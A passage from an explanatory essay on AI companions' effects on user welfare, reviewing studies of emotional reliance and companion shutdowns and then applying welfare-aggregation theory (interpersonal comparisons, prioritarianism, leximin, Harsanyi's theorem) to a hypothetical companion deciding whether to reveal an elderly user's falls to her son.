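To measure health, Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general welfare into an emotional score and a social score. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average), so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. This is much better evidence than a small study that found no effect.

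But this evidence compares warm chatbots with cold ones, and both groups talked to a chatbot every weekday. The difference would still have been zero if the conversations had done everyone the same amount of good. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) define harm by comparing a person's situation with two alternatives, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. The randomised comparison was between designs, so Daniel can't use it to judge whether his mother would be better off without a companion.

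In the trials, only the group that had a single session provides evidence about people without a regular chatbot. Compared with that group, people who discussed politics for a month ended with slightly better emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations, while people who discussed their feelings ended about the same. The comparison was not randomised. The confidence interval for the politics result, 0.08 to 0.25, is also not centred on the estimate, so one of the printed numbers may be wrong.

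### A month of talking about feelings

People who talked with a chatbot about their emotional lives initially liked it 3.9 points more than people who debated policy with one. Much of that difference later disappeared, and over the whole month they rated the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful than the policy group did. Yet they relied on it more, which included wishing they could consult it between sessions and acting on its advice. The gap in reliance grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

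Their emotional health at the end was also 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of the policy debaters. Topics were assigned at random, so the comparison is fair, but the effect is tiny. It would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did not make anyone worse off than before and only took the place of something better. Knox and colleagues would not count that as harm, because they exclude mere failures to benefit. A consequentialist does not need to decide whether it is harm, because the person misses out on the same amount of welfare either way.

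But she should be cautious about generalising. The participants were paid members of the public who had to talk about a personal topic every weekday, whether or not anything was troubling them. The result is weak evidence of how a chatbot would affect someone who turns to it on the night her husband dies.

### People who chose a companion

Surveys of existing users reach people who sought out an AI companion, but those people may have differed from non-users before they started using one.

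Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. They measured welfare with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Only 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

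Zhang and colleagues found that, among people who used the service equally intensively, those who came mainly for companionship reported lower welfare (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The coefficient was −0.32 when they identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbot, and −0.27 when they used chat histories, which 237 participants had shared. When they used people's main reason for using the service, the association was stronger among heavier users and those who disclosed more about themselves, but they could not confirm this with the other measures.

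In the same model, intensive use was itself associated with higher welfare (coefficient 0.27). A regulator who looked only at how much people used the service would therefore have judged it more favorably than one who looked at what they used it for.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using chatbots for company may lower welfare, or that people with low welfare may be more likely to use them this way. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the service mainly for company. In a model that controlled for the size of this circle but not for intensity, the coefficient for companionship was only −0.22, so existing isolation may explain part of the gap. But there is no sign in the survey that chatbots made up for having few friends, since a small circle was associated with low welfare to about the same degree whether or not people used the service for company.

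*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who were still heavy users reported lower welfare, even after adjusting for their welfare at the start. Early use did not predict later welfare on its own. The estimated effect of early use on later welfare through continued use was −0.03 standard deviations for intensity, and −0.02 for both companionship and self-disclosure.

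Zhang and colleagues think chatbots reduce welfare mainly by taking time away from other people. In their model, users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense at the second survey spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 more welfare. Multiplying the two gives an effect on welfare of about −0.02 through less time with people.

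That calculation does not justify the word "mainly". The remaining association between intensity and welfare was −0.06, three times the part explained by lost company, and the figures for companionship and self-disclosure are similar. The remaining association was not statistically significant, but that does not show it is zero. On these numbers, lost company accounts for only a quarter to a third of the association.

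The order of events is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey. A man whose friends have moved away may spend more evenings with a chatbot because he has nobody to see. In addition, 63% of participants did not return for the second survey, most of whom had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had started with lower welfare and lighter use than those who did not. A statistical correction accounts for some of this difference, but it cannot show what happened to the people who left.

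### When a company withdraws a companion

Losing a companion can also affect a user's welfare. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or removed a companion. In eleven, a whole service, character or model disappeared, as when the companion app Soulmate closed. In others, the companion remained but users could no longer do some of the things they had done with it. Replika, for example, removed erotic role-play in 2023 without announcing it first.

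For 19 of these events, Do and colleagues collected 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities devoted to the platforms, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. They used programs to classify whether each one expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list to score the emotional tone of language about grief. They then compared the posts after each event with what they would have expected from the earlier trend. To allow for changes across Reddit as a whole, they also tracked forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

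Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thinking rose immediately, as did the emotional intensity of grief-related language. The rise in suicidal expression and several other changes were greater where users lost a way of relating to their companion. Several outcomes were also worse where the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations. Companies offered no such help in 22 of the 30 cases and gave no adequate warning in 20.

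These findings are about posts, and it is hard to infer from them how individual people fared. A shutdown may bring distressed users to a forum they rarely visit, which would make its posts more negative even if nobody else felt worse. Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost all access to their companion or there was a record of users reacting badly, so the average reaction to all changes is probably milder. Two weeks is also too short to tell lasting grief from short-term distress.

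Still, interviews and questionnaires support the same conclusion. Do and colleagues describe a study by Banks of 58 Soulmate users around the time of the shutdown, which many of them spoke of as a death. They also report an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before the end of an immersive conversation reduced people's sense of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. A warning is easy to give, so a company that has decided to close a service has little excuse for not giving one.

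It is harder to say whether the company should close the service. Safety or regulation was a reason for half of the 30 changes, including Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s. A consequentialist has to weigh the distress of losing a companion against whatever harm the change prevents, and the Reddit posts are evidence only of the distress. She should also consider the risk of later withdrawal when judging whether a company should offer a companion in the first place, because offering one lets people form the attachment that makes losing it distressing.

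Keeping a companion running forever may also harm users. Knox and colleagues list the lack of a natural end to the relationship among the potentially harmful traits of companions. They reproduce a post by a Replika user who had grown anxious about what would happen to the companion if the conversations ever stopped.

### Benefits and the limits of averages

Some researchers have found clear benefits. Kirk and colleagues cite two papers whose titles state their conclusions: *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and colleagues, and *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), by Heffner and colleagues. They also cite a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues of a chatbot for mental health treatment, and they warn against applying their own results to chatbots trained for therapy. Zhang and colleagues note that outcomes can be good when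 developers design a system for psychological support.

People can get these benefits even if a study finds no improvement in their health after a month. A conversation can relieve someone's loneliness for an evening without making her less lonely in general. The mood gain in Kirk and colleagues' trial was similarly temporary, but a hedonist should still count it. If Ruth enjoys an hour with her companion every night, those hours are part of her welfare even if her questionnaire scores never change. A consequentialist has to compare them with how she would otherwise have spent the time.

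Benefits may also be concentrated in certain people. Suppose a companion improves the emotional health of one user in ten by half a standard deviation and worsens it by the same amount in another one in ten. The average effect is zero, so a trial that reports only the average will miss large changes in a fifth of users. Very rare effects are even harder to detect. Some users credit a companion with keeping them alive, while bereaved families have alleged in court that one contributed to a suicide. A month-long trial with two thousand members of the public is far too small to show whether companions prevent more deaths than they cause. How to weigh many small benefits against a few such losses is a separate moral question.

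In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. They looked for 14 behaviours that may indicate too much emotional reliance, such as deferring to the chatbot about one's feelings or claiming an exclusive bond with it. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, but signs of harm appeared in only 12 (10.5%).

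Some of those signs are convincing. One user felt guilty for not making more time for the companion. Another was sad to be confiding in a machine because there seemed to be nobody else. But the category also includes a man who was heartbroken about his wife's affair and annoyed that the chatbot had asked for his name, though his wife had caused most of that distress. The same record can also contain benefits. One woman felt relieved after discussing her family and thanked the chatbot for helping her through some of her hardest times. Nguyen and colleagues show that reliance and harm sometimes occur together, but transcripts alone cannot establish how these users would have fared without a companion.

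None of this evidence measures the welfare of people other than the user. Zhang and colleagues point out in their follow-up study that if a user spends fewer evenings with her family, they lose her company too. Neither they nor Kirk and colleagues surveyed any relatives, so for Ruth, two of the three columns in the table have no data. Daniel might sleep better knowing that his mother has someone to talk to, or he might start calling her less.

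## Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Compared with silence, persuading Ruth to tell Daniel about her falls raises her welfare by 10 points and lowers Daniel's by 6 and Maria's by 8. Adding these changes gives a net loss of 4, which favors silence. But the sum makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of welfare for all three people. Better data on each person separately would not settle whether it does, because even a complete record of Ruth's moods would not show how her points compare with Daniel's.

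### Levels, gains and scales

An ordinal scale records only order, like the finishing places in a race. A cardinal scale also records how large one gap is compared with another. Celsius and Fahrenheit are both cardinal scales. Their zeros and degree sizes differ, but on either scale the step from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the step from 20 °C to 25 °C.

The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains how a person's choices between gambles can yield a cardinal scale of their utility, a method due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose Maria prefers a week by the sea to a week at home, and a week at home to a week in hospital. If she would rather stay at home for certain than toss a coin between the sea and the hospital, then the gap between home and hospital is larger for her than the gap between the sea and home. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls objected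 that such choices express only her attitude to gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi disagreed, but even if he is right, the method gives a scale only for Maria.

Comparisons of welfare between people can be about gains or levels. If Harsanyi has a spare ticket for a Mozart concert, he wants to know which friend would gain the most enjoyment from it, not which friend is happiest. A charity looking for the worst-off person in a town has to compare levels of welfare.

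Ranking options by total welfare requires comparing how much different people gain or lose between options, but not how well off they are overall. For example, adding 10 to Ruth's welfare figure in each of three options raises every total by 10, so it doesn't change the ranking.

Leximin ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person and breaks ties by the welfare of the next worst off, so it requires welfare levels that can be compared between people. On the original figures, Ruth is worst off whatever the companion does, and leximin ranks telling Daniel highest because it gives her the most, 55. With 10 added to Ruth's figures, telling Daniel would leave him worst off at 60, and persuading would leave Ruth worst off, also at 60. Persuading would win the tie because the next worst off would have 72 instead of 65.

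Prioritarianism, which gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, needs both kinds of comparison and further information about welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a version that raises each person's welfare to a power between 0 and 1 before adding. With square roots, silence scores 24.21 in Ruth's case and persuading scores 24.16. If the true zero of welfare lies 20 points higher, all nine figures drop by 20, and silence scores 19.96 and persuading 20.04. Persuading now ranks higher even though nobody's life has changed, so anyone who uses this version has to specify what a life at zero is like.

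Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describe another version that avoids this problem. It ranks outcomes by −Σ e^(−γu), where u is each person's welfare and γ sets how much priority the worse off get. Moving the zero of the welfare scale doesn't change the ranking, but changing the unit can, because doubling every welfare figure has the same effect as doubling γ.

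| Rule | What it has to compare | Changes to the figures that never alter its ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Gains | Adding a constant to one person's figures, or multiplying everyone's by the same positive number |
| Leximin | Levels | Any change that treats everyone's figures alike and keeps their order |
| Prioritarianism with powers | Levels and gains, from a fixed zero | Multiplying everyone's by the same positive number |
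| Prioritarianism with exponentials | Levels and gains, in a fixed unit | Adding the same number to everyone's |

The choice of scale can limit the choice of moral theory. Suppose levels and gains are comparable, but the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Blackorby and Bossert report a theorem for groups of three or more. If a rule is impartial, counts a change as an improvement whenever someone gains and nobody loses, does not always favour the better off, and ignores people the choice does not affect, then it is either leximin or a rule that follows total welfare except perhaps in ties. Neither version of prioritarianism is available on such a scale.

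### Robbins's missing test

Many economists used to argue that an extra pound matters less to someone the more she already has, so it matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and moving a pound from the rich person to the poor one raises total welfare. Lionel Robbins (1932) objected that a claim about one person's priorities cannot support a comparison between two people.

Robbins argued that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's is "essentially normative" and has no place in pure science. We can find out whether a man prefers bread to beer by asking him or watching what he buys. But we can't find out this way whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000, because each may insist that he is the more satisfied, and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins wrote that testing their blood wouldn't settle the question either,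 because it wouldn't measure satisfaction.

Robbins admitted that people constantly compare satisfactions in daily life, and denied only that science supports these comparisons. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment reprinted in 1997, he described the practical implications of his dispute with another economist as "very slender". Murray Rothbard went further in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, arguing that without a unit of satisfaction, it is meaningless even to assume that two people have an equal capacity for it.

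Christian List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, accepts Robbins's point about evidence but denies that it makes comparisons impossible. He compares the problem to translation. According to the philosopher W. V. Quine, rival translation manuals can fit everything that speakers of a language say, yet people translate successfully because long-standing conventions determine which manual to use. List suggests settling welfare comparisons similarly, by assuming a fixed link between welfare and something observable, so that two people with the same observable signs would count as equally well off. The link is partly conventional but need not be arbitrary.

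A welfarist who has to act cannot avoid comparing people's welfare. If Ruth's companion keeps silent on welfarist grounds, its designers have in effect judged, even if they never say so, that her 10 points are worth no more than the 14 that Daniel and Maria would lose.

### Imagining another person's life

Harsanyi thought that we compare lives by imagining ourselves in someone else's position, with that person's psychology. Daniel should not ask how he would feel about falling in his own bathroom. He should ask how he would feel with Ruth's upbringing, her dread of being managed and her seventy-eight years. Harsanyi wrote this as

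Uᵢ(A) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

where Aᵢ stands for the resources person i has in situation A, and Rᵢ for the features of her psychology that explain why her tastes differ from other people's. V represents the psychological laws that connect these to her welfare. Because everything peculiar to her is already in Rᵢ, V is the same for everyone.

Nobody knows V, so Daniel has to use his own rough estimate, which will be less accurate for people whose culture or background is very different from his. Harsanyi replied to Robbins that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless.

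Two good matches would be enough for Daniel to convert his mother's points into his own. Suppose he concludes that she is exactly as well off with a score of 40 as he is with a score of 50, and that her 60 matches his 90. Then a gain of 20 points for her equals a gain of 40 for him, so each of her points is worth two of his. Harsanyi used this reasoning to show that anyone who accepts cardinal scales and comparisons of levels must also accept comparisons of gains.

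The weak point is V itself. We might be able to predict everything Ruth would choose from psychological laws, including her choices between gambles, and still not know whether she feels more strongly than Daniel. If welfare is pleasure, and pleasure is a real quantity in the brain, there is a common V to estimate. If welfare is instead the satisfaction of desires, it is much less clear what an estimate of V would measure.

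### Shared biology

Hardly anyone doubts that a woman with a broken hip is suffering more than her neighbour with a cold. People have similar nervous systems and behave similarly when hurt, so the simplest explanation is that similar injuries cause them similar pain. Anyone who rejects this inference will struggle to explain why she believes other people feel pain at all. In *Welfare Economics* (2004), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng imagined that in several hundred or a thousand years neurologists might measure happiness directly with a "eudaimonometer".

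Robbins could answer that the instrument would be another blood test. To calibrate it, neurologists would have to assume that similar brain activity means similar happiness in different people, which is the assumption in dispute. The assumption is still a reasonable default for pain, cold and hunger, but it helps less with tastes that people do not share. Harsanyi doubted he could ever tell whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art enjoyed it as much as they claimed. He thought that few moral decisions depend on such cases, but Ruth's may be one of them, because her wish to keep a secret from her son depends more on her history than on her nervous system.

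### Giving everyone the same range

Another approach rescales each person's welfare so that her worst possible state scores 0 and her best scores 1. Everyone's scores then have the same range, and a program can add them without estimating who feels more. In its favour, the method resembles giving each person one vote.

Scaling everyone's welfare to the same range can badly misrepresent people whose welfare varies little. Flora and Gus, two invented residents of a care home, share a lounge where an artificial companion chooses the evening's entertainment. Constant pain keeps Flora's welfare between 10 and 20, while Gus's can be anywhere from 10 to 90. The example assumes that these figures are comparable.

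| Evening | Flora | Gus | Total | Flora, rescaled | Gus, rescaled | Total, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 18 | 50 | 68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Film | 13 | 70 | 83 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.05 |

Choosing the film over music gives Gus 20 more points and Flora 5 fewer, so the film has the higher total. Rescaling favours Flora in this case, and music comes out ahead, because the 5 points she would lose are half of everything her life can offer.

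Rescaling works against Flora when the companion compares levels. Suppose an hour of a nurse's time would raise either Flora from 18 to 19 or Gus from 50 to 58. If the companion applies leximin to the original figures, it gives the hour to Flora, who is much worse off. On the rescaled figures, she starts at 0.8 and Gus at 0.5, so it gives the hour to him.

The results also depend on which states count as possible. If a designer uses only the options under consideration, then in Ruth's case silence scores 2.00 and persuading 1.57. A fourth option would be to ask Maria to take Ruth into her home, which would give Maria 20, Ruth 50 and Daniel 70. Nobody would choose it, but including it widens Maria's range from 10 points to 60, so her loss of 8 shrinks from 0.8 to 0.13. Silence still scores 2.00, while persuading rises to 2.23 and ranks first.

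Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes Daniel Hausman's argument that welfare cannot consist in satisfied preferences, because this rescaling is the only way to compare how far people's preferences are satisfied, and it is unfair. Weintraub replies that Hausman does not establish that rescaling is the only way, and that his standard of fairness would also count against other plausible theories of welfare. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, object that methods meant to give everyone's preferences equal weight may give a thermostat's as much weight as a person's, if a thermostat has preferences at all. They also point out that such methods ignore the emotional signs people ordinarily use to judge how strong a desire is.

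### How much a point of Ruth's welfare is worth

Let w be the number of Daniel's or Maria's points that equal one of Ruth's. The totals are then:

- Silence: 40w + 80 + 80 = 40w + 160
- Persuading: 50w + 74 + 72 = 50w + 146
- Telling: 55w + 60 + 70 = 55w + 130

Persuading beats silence when 50w + 146 > 40w + 160, so when 10w > 14, or w > 1.4. Telling beats persuading when 55w + 130 > 50w + 146, so when 5w > 16, or w > 3.2. Silence is therefore best below 1.4, persuading between 1.4 and 3.2, and telling above 3.2. (Telling overtakes silence at w = 2, but by then persuading is ahead of both.)

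The plain sum sets w to 1, so an error of 40 per cent in the exchange rate is enough to change the verdict. Neither imagination nor biology is nearly precise enough to rule out an error that large.

A weight above 1 corrects for the size of Ruth's points, just as an exchange rate corrects for the difference between pounds and dollars. It does not mean that she matters more than her son. It is also separate from the extra weight that a prioritarian would give her gains because she is the worst off.

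Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, interprets the weights differently. He builds on a theorem of Harsanyi's about adding up welfare, and reaches a plain sum only after multiplying each person's welfare by a suitable constant. He takes these constants to express ethical judgements about whether one person's gain justifies another's loss. Like Robbins, he treats comparisons as normative, but his interpretation makes the sum less useful. If designers set w by first deciding whether Ruth's 10 points justify Daniel and Maria's losses, the total only repeats that decision. They learn something from the total when they set w in one case and keep it for the next.

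Designers do not need an exact value for w. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, shows that even very weak assumptions about comparability can narrow the options considerably. Someone who is confident only that w lies between 0.5 and 2 cannot choose between silence and persuading but can rule out telling.

### What the companion fails to record

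Ruth's companion has far more evidence about her than about anyone else. Its evidence about Daniel comes mainly from what she says about him, and its evidence about Maria comes from a few minutes at the door. If its program counts only effects for which it has evidence, it will miss much of what happens to Daniel and Maria.

If the companion leaves out Maria's welfare, the totals are 120 for silence, 124 for persuading and 115 for telling, so persuading is best. If it also leaves out Daniel's, only Ruth's welfare counts, and telling is best with a score of 55. The same table therefore gives three different results, depending on whose welfare the companion can measure.

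Failing to detect some of the losses to other people affects the companion's choice much like a wrong value of w. Suppose the companion detects only a fraction k of each loss to Daniel and Maria. It then chooses persuading over silence if Ruth's gain of 10 exceeds 14k, which happens when k is below about 0.71. Missing three tenths of each loss is therefore enough to change its choice from silence to persuading.

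More data would help, but Maria never agreed to let her neighbour's companion study her. Asking Ruth is easier but less reliable, because she may insist that the news would devastate Daniel and has an obvious motive for believing it. Designers could instead give the companion a plausible range for what other people stand to lose and have it check whether it would make the same choice across that range. The range would be rough, but more accurate than assuming that other people lose nothing.

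### Loud reporters and utility monsters

Some people call a mild disappointment a catastrophe, and others call a broken rib a nuisance. If Daniel overstates his losses, a companion that takes him at his word gives them too much weight. In Ruth's case, correcting Daniel's figure alone would make persuading better than silence only if he had overstated his 6-point loss more than threefold.

Researchers can check for exaggeration by asking people to rate the same imaginary person's situation. If Daniel rates a stranger's sprained ankle far worse than most people do, he probably uses the scale differently. But he may instead be more sensitive to pain and so imagine the ankle hurting more, in which case his high ratings of his own pain are accurate. Rescaling everyone's ratings to the same range removes both exaggeration and real differences in intensity. If AI companions give more weight to people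 who complain loudly, users will also learn to complain more.

Robert Nozick described an extreme case of this problem, the utility monster, a being that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else to it. In terms of Ruth's case, the monster's w is so large that the other people's columns don't affect the result.

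Derek Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human life. If we cannot imagine the utility monster, our horror at the result is weak evidence against utilitarianism. But Parfit also saw that a vast population could have a similar effect, since its combined welfare can outweigh that of a few people even if none of its members is extraordinary.

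Another reply is to change the theory. Leximin stops favouring a happy monster as soon as somebody else is worse off. But it still demands great sacrifices for a miserable monster who gains very little from each one and always remains the worst off. Utilitarians can instead accept the conclusion and argue that if the monster's welfare is real, ignoring it is a prejudice in favour of beings like ourselves.

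Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers might one day build something like a utility monster. A conscious digital mind could run thousands of times faster than a human brain and so live through many subjective years in one calendar year. It might also cost far less to support, or feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. They add that rejecting utilitarianism does not avoid the problem, because such minds could have stronger claims than humans to public aid and scarce resources even if nobody violates anyone's rights.

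If Ruth's companion had any welfare, it might need its own column in the table. Its welfare would be harder to compare with Ruth's than Daniel's is, because the argument from shared biology would mostly no longer apply. A given amount of computation need not produce the same intensity of feeling in silicon as in a brain. Putting both on a range from 0 to 1 would assume that the companion's best state is as good as Ruth's, which is no safer than assuming the same of an ant and an elephant. A rough comparison might still be enough where one side has much more at stake, and on a desire theory some of the evidence would be observable. Unlike an ant, a machine could also describe its states, but such descriptions are poor evidence for now, since the chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trials claimed to have feelings when the researchers steered it to be warm.

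## Adding up welfare: total, priority and the worst off

Suppose Ruth's designers have settled how to compare people's welfare, so that a point represents the same amount of welfare for Ruth, Daniel and Maria. They still need a rule that turns the three numbers for each option into a single ranking of the options.

A utilitarian adds them up. If w₁ to wₙ are the welfare levels of the n people in an outcome, its score is

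w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

A prioritarian applies a function g to each person's welfare before adding:

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function has to keep rising, but more and more slowly (a concave shape), as the square root and the logarithm do. Raising someone's welfare from 40 to 50 adds 0.75 to the square root, while raising someone else's from 70 to 80 adds only 0.58, so the same ten points count for more when the recipient is worse off.

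Leximin has no score, because it only compares the worst-off people in two outcomes and breaks ties by the next worst off.

If the figures in Ruth's case are certain, the rules give these results:

| What the companion does | Total | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms | Place under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps silent | 200 | 24.21 | 12.45 | Third |
| Persuades Ruth | 196 | 24.16 | 12.49 | Second |
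| Tells Daniel | 185 | 23.53 | 12.35 | First |

Silence ranks first by total welfare and by the sum of square roots, persuading ranks first by the sum of logarithms, and telling ranks first by leximin. The logarithm result is easy to check by hand, because adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the welfare figures. The product is 40 × 80 × 80 = 256,000 for silence and 50 × 74 × 72 = 266,400 for persuading.

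### Conditions on a ranking

One way to choose between the rules is to ask what general conditions a ranking of outcomes should meet. The Pareto condition is that one outcome is better than another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Anonymity means that it makes no difference who has which level of welfare. All of these rules meet both conditions, but neither condition helps Ruth's companion choose, because every switch from one of its options to another makes somebody worse off.

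The rules differ over transfers of welfare. Suppose Daniel's welfare falls from 80 to 75 and Ruth's rises from 40 to 45. The total stays the same, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Prioritarians and supporters of leximin count the transfer as an improvement, a preference economists call the Pigou–Dalton condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) identifies this condition as what divides prioritarians from utilitarians.

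A ranking is separable if it never depends on how well off the unaffected people are. Total welfare, priority and leximin are all separable, but a rule that multiplies the lowest welfare level by 3, the next by 2 and the highest by 1 is not. In the encyclopedia's example, Able's welfare rises from 50 to 54, Baker's falls from 100 to 90, and Rick's stays the same. If Rick is at 70, the weighted total rises from 390 to 392, so the change is an improvement under this rule. If he is at 10, the total falls from 230 to 228, so the change makes things worse. Derek Parfit objected to a similar feature of another theory, arguing that research on ancient Egypt cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. A companion that used a rule like this might need to know how well off strangers were before deciding whether to phone Daniel.

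Continuity requires that tiny changes in welfare never reverse a ranking. Leximin violates this. It ranks an outcome with Ruth at 50 and Daniel at 90 above one with Ruth at 50 and Daniel at 60. If Ruth's welfare in the better outcome falls to 49.99, the ranking reverses, and Daniel's extra 30 points have no effect on it.

| Rule | Prefers equalising transfers | Separable | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
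| Total welfare | No | Yes | Yes |
| Priority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights by rank | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |

It has been proven that, of all possible welfarist rankings, only prioritarian ones meet all the conditions. But this will not persuade a utilitarian, who doesn't think that moving five points from one person to another makes the outcome better.

### How strong the priority should be

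Prioritarianism is a family of rules, one for each choice of g. They differ in how much extra weight they give the worse off. If g is the square root, a small gain for someone at a welfare level of 40 counts about 1.4 times as much as the same gain for someone at 80. If g is the logarithm, it counts twice as much.

Both belong to a family of functions built from powers of welfare, in which the logarithm is the case where the power approaches zero. Within this family, persuading is better than silence once the ratio passes about 1.55, and telling is better than persuading only once it passes about 28. Persuading is therefore best across a wide range of moderate views, although these figures, like any based on powers, depend on which level of welfare counts as zero.

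The right ratio is a moral question, because the ratio expresses how much people who are better off may lose for the sake of someone worse off. No evidence about Ruth could settle that question, and a developer who treats the ratio as a technical setting still answers it for every user.

Other cases can help us decide how much priority to give the worse off. Parfit introduced the priority view in a 1991 lecture with an example from Thomas Nagel. A family can move to the city, where a sick child can get treatment, or to the suburbs, which would suit a healthy child better. In Parfit's figures, the healthy child has 20 and the sick child 10 in the city, against 25 and 9 in the suburbs. Utilitarians choose the suburbs, and so do prioritarians who take the square root or logarithm of each child's welfare. To favour the city, a power function has to count a small gain at least about 3.7 times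 as much for someone at half the welfare level. If zero means the same in both cases, anyone who is confident that the family should choose the city can apply the same strength of priority to Ruth's case, where it favours persuading.

Leximin gives unlimited priority to the worst off, so it doesn't require choosing a ratio. Suppose telling Daniel would bring Ruth to 51 instead of 50, but would leave him and Maria at 52 each instead of 74 and 72. Leximin would still favour telling. In the encyclopedia's medical example, a pill could either stop one man's headaches from getting slightly worse or cure thousands of people of a serious condition that he also has. Leximin favours giving him the pill because he is slightly worse off than they are.

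Sufficientists give absolute priority only to people below some threshold of welfare, and above it they rank outcomes by total welfare. They have to choose the threshold, and their verdict can depend on it. In Ruth's case, they would favor silence with a threshold of 40, persuading with 50 and telling with 60.

### The levelling-down objection

Egalitarians in the philosophical sense hold that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Suppose Ruth's companion could lower Daniel and Maria to 40, Ruth's level under silence, so that all three were equal. Someone who valued only equality would welcome this. Most egalitarians also value welfare and would call the change worse overall. But Parfit pointed out that even they must call it better in one respect, since it removes the inequality. Many people find this absurd because the change benefits nobody.

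A prioritarian can say that it is not better in any respect. She thinks benefits to Ruth matter more because Ruth's own level is low, not because Daniel's is higher. Parfit compared this to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

Prioritarian and egalitarian views differ less in practice than this suggests. Any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total welfare minus a penalty for inequality. For the logarithmic rule, one suitable penalty in Ruth's case is 9.5 points for silence, 3.0 for persuading and 0.9 for telling. This gives scores of 190.5, 193.0 and 184.1, which keep the options in the same order as before. An egalitarian who used this penalty would agree with the logarithmic prioritarian about every choice and disagree only about why the chosen option was better. The levelling-down objection therefore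 gives designers a reason to prefer one explanation but no reason to change what the companion does.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick said little about why welfare should be added at all. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it, in his 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem concerns prospects, which are options that give each possible outcome some probability. It has three premises:

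- For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for her follows expected utility theory. This means that one can give outcomes numbers, called utilities, such that the better prospect always has the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
- The moral ranking of prospects follows expected utility theory too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. This is the *ex ante* Pareto principle.

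It follows that the moral value of an outcome is a weighted sum of people's utilities.

The reasoning is short and can be shown with just Ruth and Daniel. Each has a utility scale that runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. The moral scale runs from 0, when both are at their worst, to 1, when both are at their best. Let a be the moral value of Ruth at her best with Daniel at his worst, and b the moral value of the reverse.

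Suppose Ruth has utility r while Daniel is at his worst. By the definition of her scale, this outcome is exactly as good for her as a gamble that gives her best outcome with probability r and her worst otherwise. Daniel is at his worst either way, so by the Pareto principle the outcome and the gamble are morally equal, and both have value ar. By the same reasoning, the outcome in which Daniel has utility d and Ruth is at her worst has value bd.

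Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ruth r and Daniel d, and tails leaves both at their worst. In the other, heads gives Ruth r and leaves Daniel at his worst, while tails gives Daniel d and leaves Ruth at her worst. Each of them has the same even chance in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good for each person and therefore morally equal. If x is the moral value of Ruth at r and Daniel at d together, then

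½x = ½ar + ½bd, so x = ar + bd

Egalitarians can reject the comparison of the coin tosses. In the first toss, either both people get a good outcome or neither does, whereas in the second, one is certain to do better than the other. Egalitarians may prefer the first even though it is no better for either person. Prioritarians can accept that comparison but may reject the earlier step, because they may prefer a middling outcome for Ruth to a gamble that is equally good for her.

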